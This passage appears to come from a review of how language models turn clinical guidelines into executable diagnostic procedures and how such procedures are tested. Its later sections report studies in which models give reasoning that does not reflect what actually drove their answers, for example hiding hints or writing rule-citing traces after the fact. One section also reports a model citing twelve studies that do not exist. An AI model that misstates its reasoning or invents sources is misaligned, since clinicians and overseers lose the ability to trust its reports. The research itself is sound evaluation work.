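Some rules also matter more than others. Recommendation 1.1.5 is a small part of the pancreatic guidance, so losing it would barely change a count of correct rules. Yet it applied to seven of the 20 patients, and those seven had not yet been diagnosed. Gupta's rating scale has a similar weakness. A rule that has lost the word "urgent" might count as "still clinically effective" because the patient does get a scan, but when cancer is suspected, the delay could be the most important part of the error.

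Correct rules do not guarantee a sensible overall score either. Cao's clinician also read 51 new cases without seeing the functions' output and placed each on the same four-step scale, from "not supported" to "confirmed". The functions put all 23 cases in which the patient had the disease on one of the top two steps. Over all 51 cases, though, the functions' step matched the clinician's exactly in only 43% and was within one step in 86%. For the functions that began as guideline rules, exact agreement was 52%. A guideline may support every criterion in a function without determining which step a patient belongs on.

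### What changes when someone corrects the draft

The World Health Organization's manual for diagnosing mental disorders, which accompanies the latest International Classification of Diseases, sets out criteria much as a guideline does. Kim and Wang asked three models to turn its criteria for bipolar I, bipolar II, single-episode depression and recurrent depression into programs in Datalog, a logic language. The prompt contained one worked example, on schizophrenia. The researchers ran each program on 30 invented patients, and also asked the models to diagnose the same patients directly.

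| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with its own uncorrected program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30, and 4 more with an extra wrong diagnosis |
| Llama 3.2 | 19 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Gemini and Llama performed much worse with the uncorrected program than with no program. GPT-4o's total was the same either way, although the patients it failed on were partly different.

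The mistakes came from how the models interpreted the manual. Its criteria refer to a "history of" certain mood episodes, and GPT-4o's program applied this literally and considered only past episodes. It gave no diagnosis to a patient who was having a first mood episode, a mixed one with both manic and depressive symptoms. Gemini's program ignored patients' history, possibly because the schizophrenia example did not need it. Llama's program counted symptoms without separating the essential ones from the rest and used a threshold that is not in the manual. It diagnosed 25 of the 30 patients with bipolar I, but only eight of those 25 had it.

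Kim and Wang then corrected GPT-4o's program, adding 57 lines and removing 10, which brought it from 107 lines to 154. Most of the new lines dealt with mixed episodes. GPT-4o had defined a mixed episode as a manic and a depressive episode together, but in the manual a mixed episode has its own symptom thresholds, and when it applies, manic and depressive episodes are not counted. Correcting this part took considerable knowledge of the field. The fix for current episodes took only 10 new lines.

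The corrected program diagnosed all 30 patients correctly. This is weak evidence of how it would do on new patients, because Kim and Wang took the correct diagnoses from their own finished program, after checking the results against the manual. The models also date from 2024. The experiment does show that the program's errors could be repaired. Once someone noticed that the program looked only at past episodes, a few lines of code fixed the problem for every future patient. When GPT-4o diagnosed the patients directly, it gave eight wrong answers, and there was no comparable code to correct.

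### Model-built and expert-written knowledge compared

When an expert's procedure is the answer key, the model's procedure can match it but cannot score higher. Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving the same diagnostic system either expert-written or model-built knowledge and comparing the results.

The expert-written version used summaries of diagnostic guidelines that specialists had prepared for DiReCT, a set of 511 annotated hospital notes. For the other version, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, extracted pairs of a finding and a diagnosis from published case reports, such as dizziness and high blood pressure. It searched textbooks, research articles and reference works for an explanation of the link, then looked for support in different sources and discarded the explanation if it found none. In the team's example, the model first explains dizziness as a result of poorly controlled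 blood pressure, but drops that explanation after finding drug sources that show the blood pressure medicine could be the cause. About half of all draft explanations passed these checks. Raters gave a random sample of 100 an average score of 5.58 out of 6 for medical accuracy.

DeepSeek-V3 then diagnosed the patients in DiReCT using each version. It named the exact diagnosis in 65.3% of cases with either one. When it picked out the same findings as the physicians, its reasons matched theirs 75.9% of the time with the model-built knowledge and 61.1% with the expert-written summaries. Another language model judged the matches, and its verdicts agreed reasonably well with human experts' verdicts.

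This is encouraging for knowledge built without experts, but that knowledge consists of separate facts. A decision procedure also has conditions and branches, which are meant to keep the stages of a diagnosis apart, and accurate facts alone don't do that. In an analysis of the explanations for 100 cases, only 1.5% contained a medical falsehood, but 20.7% attached a reason to the wrong diagnosis along the way. Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient who was short of breath on exertion. The model went straight from this symptom to a specific type of heart failure, while experts would at first have suspected only heart failure in general.

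In 2024, Miao and colleagues found a similar gap between how well models identify the parts of a procedure and how well they put them together. They had GPT-4 and Claude 2 draw trees that sort five cancers into subtypes by their molecular markers. Clinicians then compared every branch with trees of their own, without knowing which model had drawn which tree. Given the guideline text, both models found about 82% of the subtypes and more than 83% of the markers, but only 72.5% of GPT-4's branches and 54.2% of Claude 2's were valid.

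Without the guideline text, the figures were 46.7% and 39.3%. With only five cancers and large differences between them, neither improvement was statistically significant. For acute myeloid leukaemia, however, adding the text raised the share of GPT-4's branches that were valid from zero to 92.3%. Invented subtypes also fell from 37% to 3% of those that GPT-4 listed.

### Whether a second attempt gives the same logic

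A specialist's approval covers only the version of the procedure they reviewed. If the model wrote the procedure again from the same guideline, the logic might differ, and the approval would not apply to the new version.

Running two versions of a procedure on the same patients is a better test of whether they differ than comparing their wording, because differently worded rules can mean the same thing. Gupta and colleagues got 40 pancreatic rules from their three-step method and 42 from the single prompt, partly because the single prompt tended to split one rule into several with the same meaning. For the CT recommendation, software could run both versions on all 768 combinations in a moment. If one version had "over 60" instead of "60 and over", the two would disagree on 127 of them.

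In Kim and Wang's results, the three uncorrected programs, all written from the same text, gave the same answer for only four of the 30 patients. When the models diagnosed the patients directly, all three agreed on 20. Two programs written by one model would probably differ less than these three, which came from different models. Still, a program applies one reading of the manual to every patient, so a single misreading, such as that of "history of", can change the result for many of them.

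A model's temperature controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Developers can set it to zero to reduce the variation, but some may remain. Cao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 349 cases five times at temperature zero, and its accuracy varied slightly between runs with plain-text criteria but not with GuideSkill's code. The experiment tested the use of finished criteria, but a model that varies when it applies criteria may also vary when it writes them.

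A hospital can avoid most of the problem by saving the version of the procedure its specialist approved and using only that one. It then needs a new version only when the guideline changes.

### When the guideline changes

Guidelines can change faster than researchers publish. Gupta and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2025. According to its reference list, NICE updated its suspected cancer guideline in January and April 2026, before the journal accepted the paper in July.

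When a guideline is updated, the simplest option is to have the model rewrite the whole procedure. But the model may also change rules whose recommendations stayed the same, so the specialist would have to check everything again. Rewriting only the rules for the changed passages avoids rechecking the rest, if source links show which rules those are. This works less well when a committee reorganises the whole guideline.

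The GuideSkill results suggest that even partial updates need a specialist. When Cao and colleagues used patient cases to revise their functions, they instructed the model never to weaken an existing guideline recommendation. The clinician still found that one function needed major revision, because the model had mistaken a peculiarity of one case for a general pattern and replaced a correct rule with an inappropriate one.

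A model could update the procedure even sooner if it worked directly from new research instead of waiting for the committee. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict a committee's decisions. In August 2025 they gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the 2021 edition of a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, let them search the web, and asked them to propose an update. The new edition, still confidential at the time, came out in October with 30 substantive changes.

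OpenAI's model predicted 40% of the changes and Gemini predicted 36.7%, counting each partial match as half. Each scored 10% on the five changes to diagnosis and staging. Both models overstated new evidence and treated drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard in Germany. OpenAI's model also cited 12 studies that do not exist.

When Knauer and colleagues asked the same model for specific facts about 80 well-known trials, one trial at a time, it scored 99.2%. In its long draft of the guideline, it got 11 of 13 trial results right in the first half but only 5 of 13 in the second. These samples are small, but the results are a reason to convert a long guideline in sections instead of all at once.

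The results suggest that people should keep deciding what the new evidence means, and that a model should be used only after they have written down their conclusions. The results do not show how well a current model would convert a finished guideline, because committees do far more than translate a text and both models are now more than a year old.

Models were more useful for finding mistakes in published guidelines. Knauer and colleagues used Gemini to look for errors in 28 German cancer guidelines and OpenAI's model to check what Gemini flagged. The two models found a median of 16.5 language errors per document, as well as several medical errors. One was in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. This mistake could have put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group and changed their first treatment.

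A procedure that reproduced this guideline exactly would have included the wrong formula, so it makes sense to look for such errors before converting the text. The search cost less than 50 cents per guideline, and people needed 10 to 15 minutes to verify the results. Nobody checked the full guidelines by hand, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

The specialist who reviews an updated procedure can also compare it with the old one. If software runs both versions on the same test patients, every difference in the results should correspond to a change in the guideline. For example, if NICE adds its proposed recommendation for people aged 60 and over who have lost more than 5% of their weight, and leaves the CT recommendation alone, the CT rule should give the same answer as before for all 768 combinations. A different answer for any of them would mean that the model had made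 a change that isn't in the guideline.

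## Applying the procedure to a patient's record

Applying an approved procedure to a patient takes four steps. Software chooses the procedures that fit the patient, reads the findings they need from the record, evaluates the conditions, and reports the conclusion with a trace. The trace lists the conditions the software evaluated, the values it used and the branch it took. A language model usually reads the record, because most medical notes are free text. Either a model or a rule engine can evaluate the conditions.

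### One patient, step by step

In this invented example, a 64-year-old man sees his GP in September. His weight has dropped from 82 kg to 76 kg since May, and a blood test in August showed diabetes for the first time. According to his notes, he has no abdominal pain. The notes contain nothing about his back, his bowels, nausea or vomiting, or whether he has ever smoked.

The recommendation on CT scans is number 1.2.5 in the suspected cancer guideline from NICE. For this patient, the trace could look like this:

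```
NICE 1.2.5: CT scan for possible pancreatic cancer

Aged 60 or over            yes            64 (date of birth)
Weight loss                yes            82 kg in May, 76 kg in September
At least one of seven      yes
    new-onset diabetes     yes            blood test, August
    abdominal pain         no             GP note, September
    back pain              not recorded
    constipation           not recorded
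    diarrhoea              not recorded
    nausea                 not recorded
    vomiting               not recorded

Result: consider an urgent, direct access CT scan,
        or an urgent ultrasound if CT is not available
```

The doctor can compare each "yes" with the note or test result beside it and look up 1.2.5 in the guideline. The rule leads only to a scan, so a diagnosis would depend on the result.

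The same man may also qualify under other recommendations. In April 2026 NICE adopted its draft recommendation on unexplained weight loss as number 1.13.2. His loss of 7.3% in about four months is above that recommendation's 5% threshold. Recommendation 1.3.1 is to offer a stool test for hidden blood to people aged 50 and over with unexplained weight loss.

Both of these require the weight loss to be "unexplained", but the CT recommendation does not. Diabetes can cause weight loss, so the GP has to judge whether this man's weight loss is explained. If all three rules used a single "weight loss" finding, the GP would not get to make that judgement.

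### Choosing which procedures to run

A rule engine can evaluate hundreds of rules almost instantly, so the simplest policy is to run all of them. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called VerClin, whose rule engine checks every guideline in the collection against the patient, so no applicable guideline is missed because of a poor search. Running the whole NICE guideline on the constructed patient would return all three recommendations, whereas a program limited to pancreatic cancer from the start would return only the CT scan.

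Language models perform less well when given many guidelines at once. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a small model write treatment plans for lung cancer. When they gave it the guidance for all nine treatment scenarios instead of only the relevant one, its score for agreement with the plans of the patients' own doctors fell from 65.5 to 49.8 out of 100.

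A system that questions patients also has to choose a flowchart, because going through a hundred would take too long. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built one around 100 expert-written flowcharts from a family guide by the American Medical Association. The flowcharts mostly end in advice, such as seeing a doctor, rather than a diagnosis. The patient gives their age and sex and describes the problem in their own words. A text search then shortlists ten flowcharts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini picks one.

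The system picked the right flowchart for 84.66% of opening statements, all of which language models had invented for the test. Many of the mistakes came from complaints that people often mention together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. The right flowchart was among the first three search results in 95.29% of cases, so Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients those three as well.

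GuideSkill has a model propose five possible diagnoses and then runs the function for each, so a disease that the model doesn't propose is never checked. Cao and colleagues analysed 749 wrong answers and found that the correct disease code was missing from the five candidates in 456 of them. In about three quarters of those 456, though, the model had proposed a related condition with a different code, so it had missed the disease entirely in only about a quarter.

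### Reading the findings

*Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* (Schubert, Soyka and colleagues, 2025) tested an older system, using GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 17 simulated reports of patients with headaches. A human expert chose the guideline, because the one GPT-4 suggested existed in only 12 of the 17 cases. The model then judged whether the report met each diagnostic criterion, one at a time. GPT-4 was right on 67 of 77 criteria (87%) and Claude 3 on 62 of 74 (84%).

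The system did worse on reports written by physicians, which covered four other neurological conditions. It judged 24 of 31 criteria correctly (77%), ranging from all seven for a stroke to six of ten for a brain haemorrhage. These samples are tiny and both models are several generations old. But GPT-4 also recognised 16 of 17 reports in which the stated diagnosis was wrong. It did better on the overall verdict than on the criteria meant to support it, so a correct verdict does not show that the model read each finding correctly.

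The chance of at least one reading error grows with the number of findings, just as the chance of a mistake grows with the number of rules. The constructed patient's age comes from a database field, but the model has to read the other eight findings, weight loss and the seven features, from the notes. If it reads each one correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right in about 66% of cases. At 87% per finding, it would get all eight right in about 33%.

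Most of these errors would not change the conclusion for this man. For example, he still qualifies for the scan if the model wrongly records nausea. The result depends mainly on his weight loss and his diabetes. With the same 95% accuracy, the rule would give the right answer for him about 92% of the time.

The errors matter more for another man of 64 who has lost weight but has none of the seven features. If the model wrongly records even one of them, the rule will recommend a scan. With the same accuracy, this would happen about 29% of the time. A doctor can catch this kind of error by checking the findings marked "yes". When the software makes no recommendation, the doctor has to check the ones marked "no" or "not recorded" instead, which is easy to forget when nothing has appeared on the screen.

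Real records are also much longer than vignettes. *GuideTree* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used records that typically contained 23 to 29 documents, and one contained 106. Its system reviews records for purposes such as deciding insurance claims, but it has to find the same sort of evidence as a diagnostic system. A model first writes a very short summary of each document, and the system uses these summaries only to choose which documents to open for each condition. The model then reads those documents in full and returns a yes or no with the relevant excerpts. To establish diabetic nerve damage, for example, one check looks for the diagnosis in discharge papers and another looks for an abnormal nerve test in examination reports.

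Questioning a patient directly avoids searching through old notes. In the self-triage system, a model classifies each reply as yes, no, uncertain or irrelevant. The system moves along the flowchart only after a clear answer and otherwise asks again. Liu and colleagues tested it on 37,200 replies, all written by language models, and counted its response as acceptable for 99.10% of them.

That figure includes the times the system did not move on. When replies were deliberately vague, such as "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible", the system read the answer correctly and moved on in only 23% of cases. In the rest, it nearly always asked for confirmation, which takes more of the patient's time but is safe. Errors on short replies such as "Nope" are more worrying, because the system confidently followed the wrong branch in 1.89% of cases. Over five such questions, the chance of at least one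 of these errors would be about 9%.

### Execution by a model and by a rule engine

Given correct findings, a rule engine can go wrong only if the procedure or its code is wrong, but a language model can also take the wrong branch of a correct procedure. This is unlikely with a rule as short as the one for the CT scan, but more likely with longer procedures, which have branches that depend on the order of the checks.

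Lu and colleagues measured the difference with a system called MedDEx. It plans treatment rather than diagnosing, so its results don't measure diagnostic accuracy, but following a guideline's branches is much the same task in both. A model reads the record and fills in a fixed set of findings. A rule engine uses these findings to work out the cancer's stage and follows the guideline to a treatment scenario, and the model then writes a plan for that scenario. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the code for the rules, and the researchers checked the code before the tests.

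In the most direct comparison, Lu and colleagues gave a small model and the rule engine the same findings and the correct cancer stage. Each had to choose one of nine scenarios for treating lung cancer. They then tried to improve the model's choices with increasingly elaborate prompts.

| Method | Same scenario as the doctor's plan |
|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model with the guideline's rules for choosing | 59.5% |
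| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, with nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| The same, with the majority answer of five attempts | 36.1% |
| Rule engine | 79.9% |

Giving the model the rules greatly improved its results, but asking it to reason about them did not help further, and the worked examples made its results much worse. The gap between the model and the rule engine was widest for cancers that had spread, where the model's best result was 52.1%, compared with the engine's 86.8%. For those patients, the engine runs its checks in a fixed order, starting with whether the tumour has a mutation that certain drugs can target and whether the disease has progressed after earlier treatment.

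The rule engine's 79.9% measures how often it agreed with the scenario that a keyword program had picked out of the plan written by the patient's own doctor. The disagreements, a fifth of cases, are not necessarily errors in executing the rules, because doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from a guideline and the keyword program may have misread some plans. When the model was wrong, it often chose a scenario from the right broader group. When Lu and colleagues counted only the group, the model with step-by-step reasoning matched the rule engine at 94.2%.

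A second benchmark tests execution more directly, because the answers to its 7,458 cases are based on published decision trees rather than doctors' plans. With the same small model, MedDEx reached a conclusion score of 96.3 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the best of six methods that left the decisions to the model. Its lead was less than half a point on a multiple-choice benchmark, where the rules often left several options open and the model had to choose between them.

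The rule engine's performance depends on the quality of the findings it receives. When the full MedDEx system supplied them, the engine chose the same scenario as the doctor in 67.0% of cases. It did so in only 24.7% of cases when it used the same rules with a free-text description of the patient and a stage estimated by the model.

All of the models in these tests had only seven or eight billion parameters, and a stronger model makes far fewer execution errors. In Cao and colleagues' repeated runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, average accuracy was 60.9% with GuideSkill's code and 60.6% when the model applied the same criteria as plain text. So for a capable model, the main advantage of a rule engine may be repeatability.

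A fixed procedure can make decisions much more repeatable, even when a model does all the reading. Ge and colleagues ran GuideTree five times on the same records of people with chronic diseases, and its decisions agreed 99% of the time, compared with 78% when the model received everything in one long prompt. GuideTree's agreement fell to 88% when the order of the checks could vary. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a system can misread a note the same way every time. GuideTree scored 92 out of 100 for accuracy on these records.

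### When a finding is missing

The constructed patient's notes do not include whether he has ever smoked. NICE's recommendation 1.1.2 is to offer an urgent chest X-ray to people aged 40 and over who have at least two unexplained symptoms from a list, or at least one if they have ever smoked. Weight loss is the only listed symptom in his notes. If the GP considers it unexplained, whether to offer the X-ray depends only on whether he has ever smoked.

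A logic program like those of Gupta and colleagues, which counts missing data as false, would handle this man as if he had never smoked and would not recommend the X-ray. If he had in fact smoked for 30 years, he would miss a test that the guideline recommends offering him, and the program's output would look the same as for someone who had never smoked.

VerClin keeps missing findings separate by giving every condition one of four values: supported by the record, contradicted by it, both, or unknown. "Both" covers conflicting notes, such as one saying that a patient has never smoked and another saying that he gave up in 2010. A rule that joins conditions with "and" fails if any of them is contradicted, and a rule that joins them with "or" is satisfied if any of them is supported. Unknown findings therefore matter only if they could still change the result, as these variations on the CT rule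 show.

| What the record contains | If missing means absent | If missing stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 64, weight loss, new diabetes, other features not recorded | Consider CT | Consider CT |
| Aged 64, weight loss, none of the seven features recorded | No recommendation | Unresolved: ask about the features |
| Aged 64, new diabetes, weight not recorded | No recommendation | Unresolved: ask about weight |
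| Aged 58, new diabetes, weight not recorded | No recommendation | No recommendation |

The last patient is too young for the rule, so there is no need to ask about weight to apply it. The lack of a recommendation doesn't rule out cancer, though, and NICE advises doctors to consider a review for people who have a symptom associated with cancer but don't meet the criteria for referral or tests.

VerClin also tries to resolve the unknown conditions that matter. A model searches the record again for evidence on those conditions alone, and it must cite the evidence it used. If it can't, the condition stays unknown. The rule engine then runs again with any new values. This can recover a finding that the first reading missed, but a smoking history that nobody recorded can only come from the patient.

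VerClin is less cautious about exclusions, which block a recommendation only if the record supports them. For example, NICE's advice on people with an abnormal pancreas on imaging applies only to those without jaundice. If the procedure lists jaundice as an exclusion and the notes don't mention it, the recommendation goes ahead. If the procedure instead lists "no jaundice" as a required condition, the same notes leave the recommendation unresolved. Both are reasonable readings of the same sentence, so a specialist reviewing the procedure needs to know which one the model has written.

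Fan and colleagues tested VerClin on health conversations, and graders scored the written answers. On one benchmark of questions from clinicians, VerClin scored 74.4, while the same underlying model scored 69.9 when it was given the five most relevant guideline passages instead. Without the second look at unknown conditions, VerClin's score fell by 8.65 points. VerClin also scored higher on a second benchmark, 50.4 to 45.7, and tied on a third. These results somewhat overstate how well VerClin performs, because the researchers had used its failures on the same benchmarks to correct it. The scores measure the quality of answers, not of diagnoses. In addition, no program checks whether the final answer follows the rules that VerClin matched.

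Recording a finding as unknown helps only if the procedure treats unknown findings differently from absent ones. GuideSkill's standard version instructs the model to mark unstated findings as unknown, while a cheaper version treats them as absent. But the functions that Cao and colleagues show in their paper check whether each finding "is True", so unknown and absent have the same effect. This may be why the cheaper version was only 0.34 percentage points less accurate on published case reports. Another possible reason is that doctors who write case reports tend to mention the negative findings that matter, which busy doctors often leave out of routine notes.

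### Combining the procedure with the model's ranking

In a differential diagnosis, several procedures may return some support for different diseases. GuideSkill chooses between them by giving each of the model's five candidates a score:

S = a × model rank score + (1 − a) × procedure score

The model rank score is 1 for the model's first choice, 1/2 for its second, 1/3 for its third, and so on. The procedure score comes from the four-step scale: 0 for "not supported", 1/3 for "compatible", 2/3 for "strongly suggestive" and 1 for "confirmed". The weight a ranges from 0, where only the procedure score counts, to 1, where only the model rank score counts. The default is 0.5.

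Suppose the constructed patient has his scan, which shows a swollen pancreas, and then a biopsy. The model ranks pancreatic cancer first, followed by autoimmune pancreatitis, an inflammation that can look like cancer on a scan. The biopsy meets the criteria that confirm autoimmune pancreatitis, while the case is only compatible with cancer under the cancer procedure.

| Diagnosis | Model rank score | Procedure score | S with a = 0.5 |
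|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 1 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| Autoimmune pancreatitis | 1/2 | 1 | 0.750 |

The procedure overturns the model's first choice. If the case had been "strongly suggestive" of cancer, cancer would have scored 0.833 and stayed first. With the default weight, a second choice must be two steps higher on the scale than the first to overtake it.

One of Cao and colleagues' examples does not fit this default. The patient had stomach ulcers, and a biopsy showed granulomas. The model ranked Crohn's disease first and sarcoidosis second, while the procedures rated Crohn's "strongly suggestive" and sarcoidosis "confirmed". With the default weight, the formula gives Crohn's 0.833 and sarcoidosis 0.750, but the reported answer is sarcoidosis, which was correct. The formula produces that answer only if a is below 0.4. To let a doctor reproduce the decision, a trace for this kind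 of system has to include the weight and the model's ranking as well as the conditions.

The best weight also varied between the team's four benchmarks. It was about 0.5 for two of them, about 0.35 for the patients with acute abdominal pain, and close to 0 for a set of difficult exam-style questions.

The ranking is the part of the score that a doctor cannot check against a guideline. At the default weight, it gives the model's first choice 0.25 more than the second. If the procedures give no support to any of the five candidates, the first choice still has the highest score, 0.5, and the system names it as the diagnosis.

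## Testing whether the procedure produced the diagnosis

A language model can cite every step of a procedure without having used it to reach the diagnosis. Given the NICE recommendation on CT scans and the record of the 64-year-old man with weight loss and new diabetes, it may apply the rule, or it may choose a scan because the case looks typical of pancreatic cancer and write out the rule afterwards. The trace could be identical either way. The difference would matter only for a less typical patient, when applying the rule and judging by how typical the case looks would lead to different decisions.

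Experiments outside medicine show that models often don't mention what influenced their answers. A common method is to put a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's tests of 12 open models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on their training than on their size. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

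### Changing the procedure

To find out whether a model is using the procedure, a tester can edit the procedure and run the model on the same patient again. For the test below, the man's record marks the other six features on NICE's list as absent.

| Change | Answer if the model follows the procedure | Answer if it relies on its memory of NICE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consider CT | Consider CT |
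| His age becomes 58 | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| His record now includes back pain | Consider CT | Consider CT |
| The procedure's age threshold becomes 65 | No recommendation | Consider CT |
| The procedure's list no longer includes diabetes | No recommendation | Consider CT |

Only the last two changes reveal which source the model used, because a model that had memorised the guideline would also withdraw the scan when his age is changed to 58. The tester should repeat each version several times, since a model's answer can change by chance. The prompt also has to tell the model to follow the procedure even where it departs from the published guideline. Otherwise, a model that notices the odd threshold and uses 60 instead is arguably right to do so.

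Guideline updates allow a similar test without an invented threshold. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) compares what a model recommends when it is given the old recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline, the old recommendation alone, or neither. If the model recommends the same thing in all three cases, the new evidence probably had no effect.

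In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited models' written intermediate steps, though not on medical tasks. In one task, 12 open models traced a short computer program line by line and then gave its output. The team changed a value in the trace and asked for the output again. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but in only 16% did its output also match the edited trace after the change. It had probably worked out the answer from the program without using the trace.

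Stronger instructions to trust the edited steps helped little. Having the model pass the steps to a separate tool that computed the conclusion worked much better. The loss of consistency after an edit then fell below three percentage points in most combinations of model and task. For a clinical procedure, a rule engine can compute the conclusion in the same way.

The models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. A doctor who corrects a finding in a model's checklist should therefore rerun the procedure in a rule engine rather than rely on the model to revise its conclusion. Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so current models with reasoning on may do better.

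### Changing the findings

A tester can keep the procedure fixed and change one fact about the patient. *MedGuideX* includes such a test, with the guideline passage in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 cases and two variants of each, one that should change the recommended action and one that should not. The paper's nine-billion-parameter model, also called MedGuideX, chose the right action for 61 of the 100 variants that should change the action and 70 of the 100 that should not.

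A model can get a single answer right by luck, so a stricter score counts a case only if the model gets both the original and the variant right. In cases where the correct action changed between the two, MedGuideX got both right 51 times, compared with 35 for the general model its developers built it from. GPT-6.1 Sol also supplied the answer key, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the key.

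Models seem worse at dropping a conclusion than at reaching one. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), 28 models averaged 57.7% accuracy when a change in the patient should trigger a safety rule, but 37.1% when it should make the rule stop applying. A model with the same tendency in diagnosis would keep a disease on its list of possible diagnoses after the finding that put it there turned out to be wrong.

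Other researchers delete the findings that a model cites and count how often its answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions this way, and only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) blanked out one reasoning step at a time for ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed.

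Even a rule engine that follows the procedure exactly can score well below 100% on this test. Suppose a 64-year-old has weight loss, new diabetes and back pain, and the trace for the CT rule cites all four facts. Without the age or the weight loss, the rule no longer recommends a scan. It still recommends one if only the diabetes or only the back pain is removed, because it needs just one of the two. The rule engine would therefore score 50%. Exam cases often contain several findings that point to the same disease, so a low score does not prove that the model ignored them.

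Chance can also raise the score. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed 39.8% of the model's incorrect answers and 21.2% of its correct ones. They suspect that correct answers often come from shortcuts. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that low-confidence answers may change after almost any edit. In their worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o mini changed its answer after one of three rewordings that kept all the facts. A written procedure helps with both problems because it specifies in advance which deletions should change the result.

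Deleting findings singly can also miss errors that depend on a combination. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, took 500 cases, selected eight findings in each, and showed five small open models all 256 combinations. They measured the margin by which a model preferred a diagnosis to its closest rival, and calculated the joint effect of two findings as:

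joint effect = margin with both − margin with A only − margin with B only + margin with neither

For example, if the margin is −1 with neither finding and 0 with either one alone, each finding adds 1 by itself, and adding their separate effects would give a margin of 1. If the margin with both findings is actually 3, the joint effect is 2.

Five medical reviewers judged whether 130 of the strong effects made medical sense. After settling their disagreements, they rated 111 as valid, 8 as questionable and 11 as invalid. All 11 invalid effects were among the 20 that the team had picked because an absent finding seemed to raise support for a diagnosis. In some, the absence of recent travel raised a model's support for an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Deleting one finding at a time would have detected none of the 11, and testing pairs would have detected four. This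 comparison is biased towards larger combinations because the team had found the 11 by searching groups of up to three findings.

The 130 effects were not a random sample, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate. They do suggest that a useful way to test any procedure is to remove the findings that none of its conditions mention, several at a time, and check that the conclusion stays the same. The CT rule has no condition about travel, so deleting "no recent travel" from the notes should not change its conclusion.

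### Comparing each step with the one the rule requires

Testers can also compare the steps that a model writes with the correct ones. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with MEGA-CDP, a benchmark built from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions and quoted the guideline sentences supporting every node. Its instructions were to test one variable per question, add no outside knowledge, and never ask whether the diagnosis was already clear. Each route from the top of a tree to a conclusion became a reference pathway, and GPT-5.2 wrote a vignette to fit each of the 42,353 pathways.

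The team checked material from 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the pathways. They mainly checked whether the tree, pathway and vignette agreed, so they could have missed a condition that GPT-5.2 had left out of all three.

The test covered 16 models and 7,458 cases. Each model received the whole guideline and a vignette, and wrote out its steps and its decision. GPT-5.4 mini then scored how well each written step matched each reference step, from 0 to 1. Software lined up the two sequences in order and averaged the mismatch over the K pairs in the best alignment:

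pathway cost = (1/K) × sum of (1 − match score)

A cost of 0% is a perfect match. Suppose the reference pathway checks age, then weight loss, then the seven features, and a model checks only age and the features. Two pairs match perfectly and the weight loss step matches nothing, so the cost is 1/3, or 33%. If the model checks all three in reverse order, only the middle step matches and the cost is 67%. NICE does not rank these conditions, so a harmless change of order can have a higher cost than a missing condition.

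In a second version of the test, the models had to question a simulated patient, and their questions counted as the steps.

| Model | Pathway cost, full vignette | Correct decisions, full vignette | Pathway cost, asking questions | Correct decisions, asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% |
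| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 28.7% |

GPT-5.4 followed the pathways most closely but made fewer correct decisions than Qwen3-235B. Models with extra medical training had no consistent advantage. When two people compared pairs of pathways by eye, their preferences agreed with the calculated score in 90% of cases, as often as they agreed with each other.

The questions a model asks are better evidence than the steps it writes, because they show what it did and not just how it described its reasoning. If the procedure includes a condition about weight loss, a model that never asks about weight loss and is not told about it cannot have applied that condition. A model given the full vignette at the start, however, can choose a diagnosis first and then write steps that follow the guideline perfectly.

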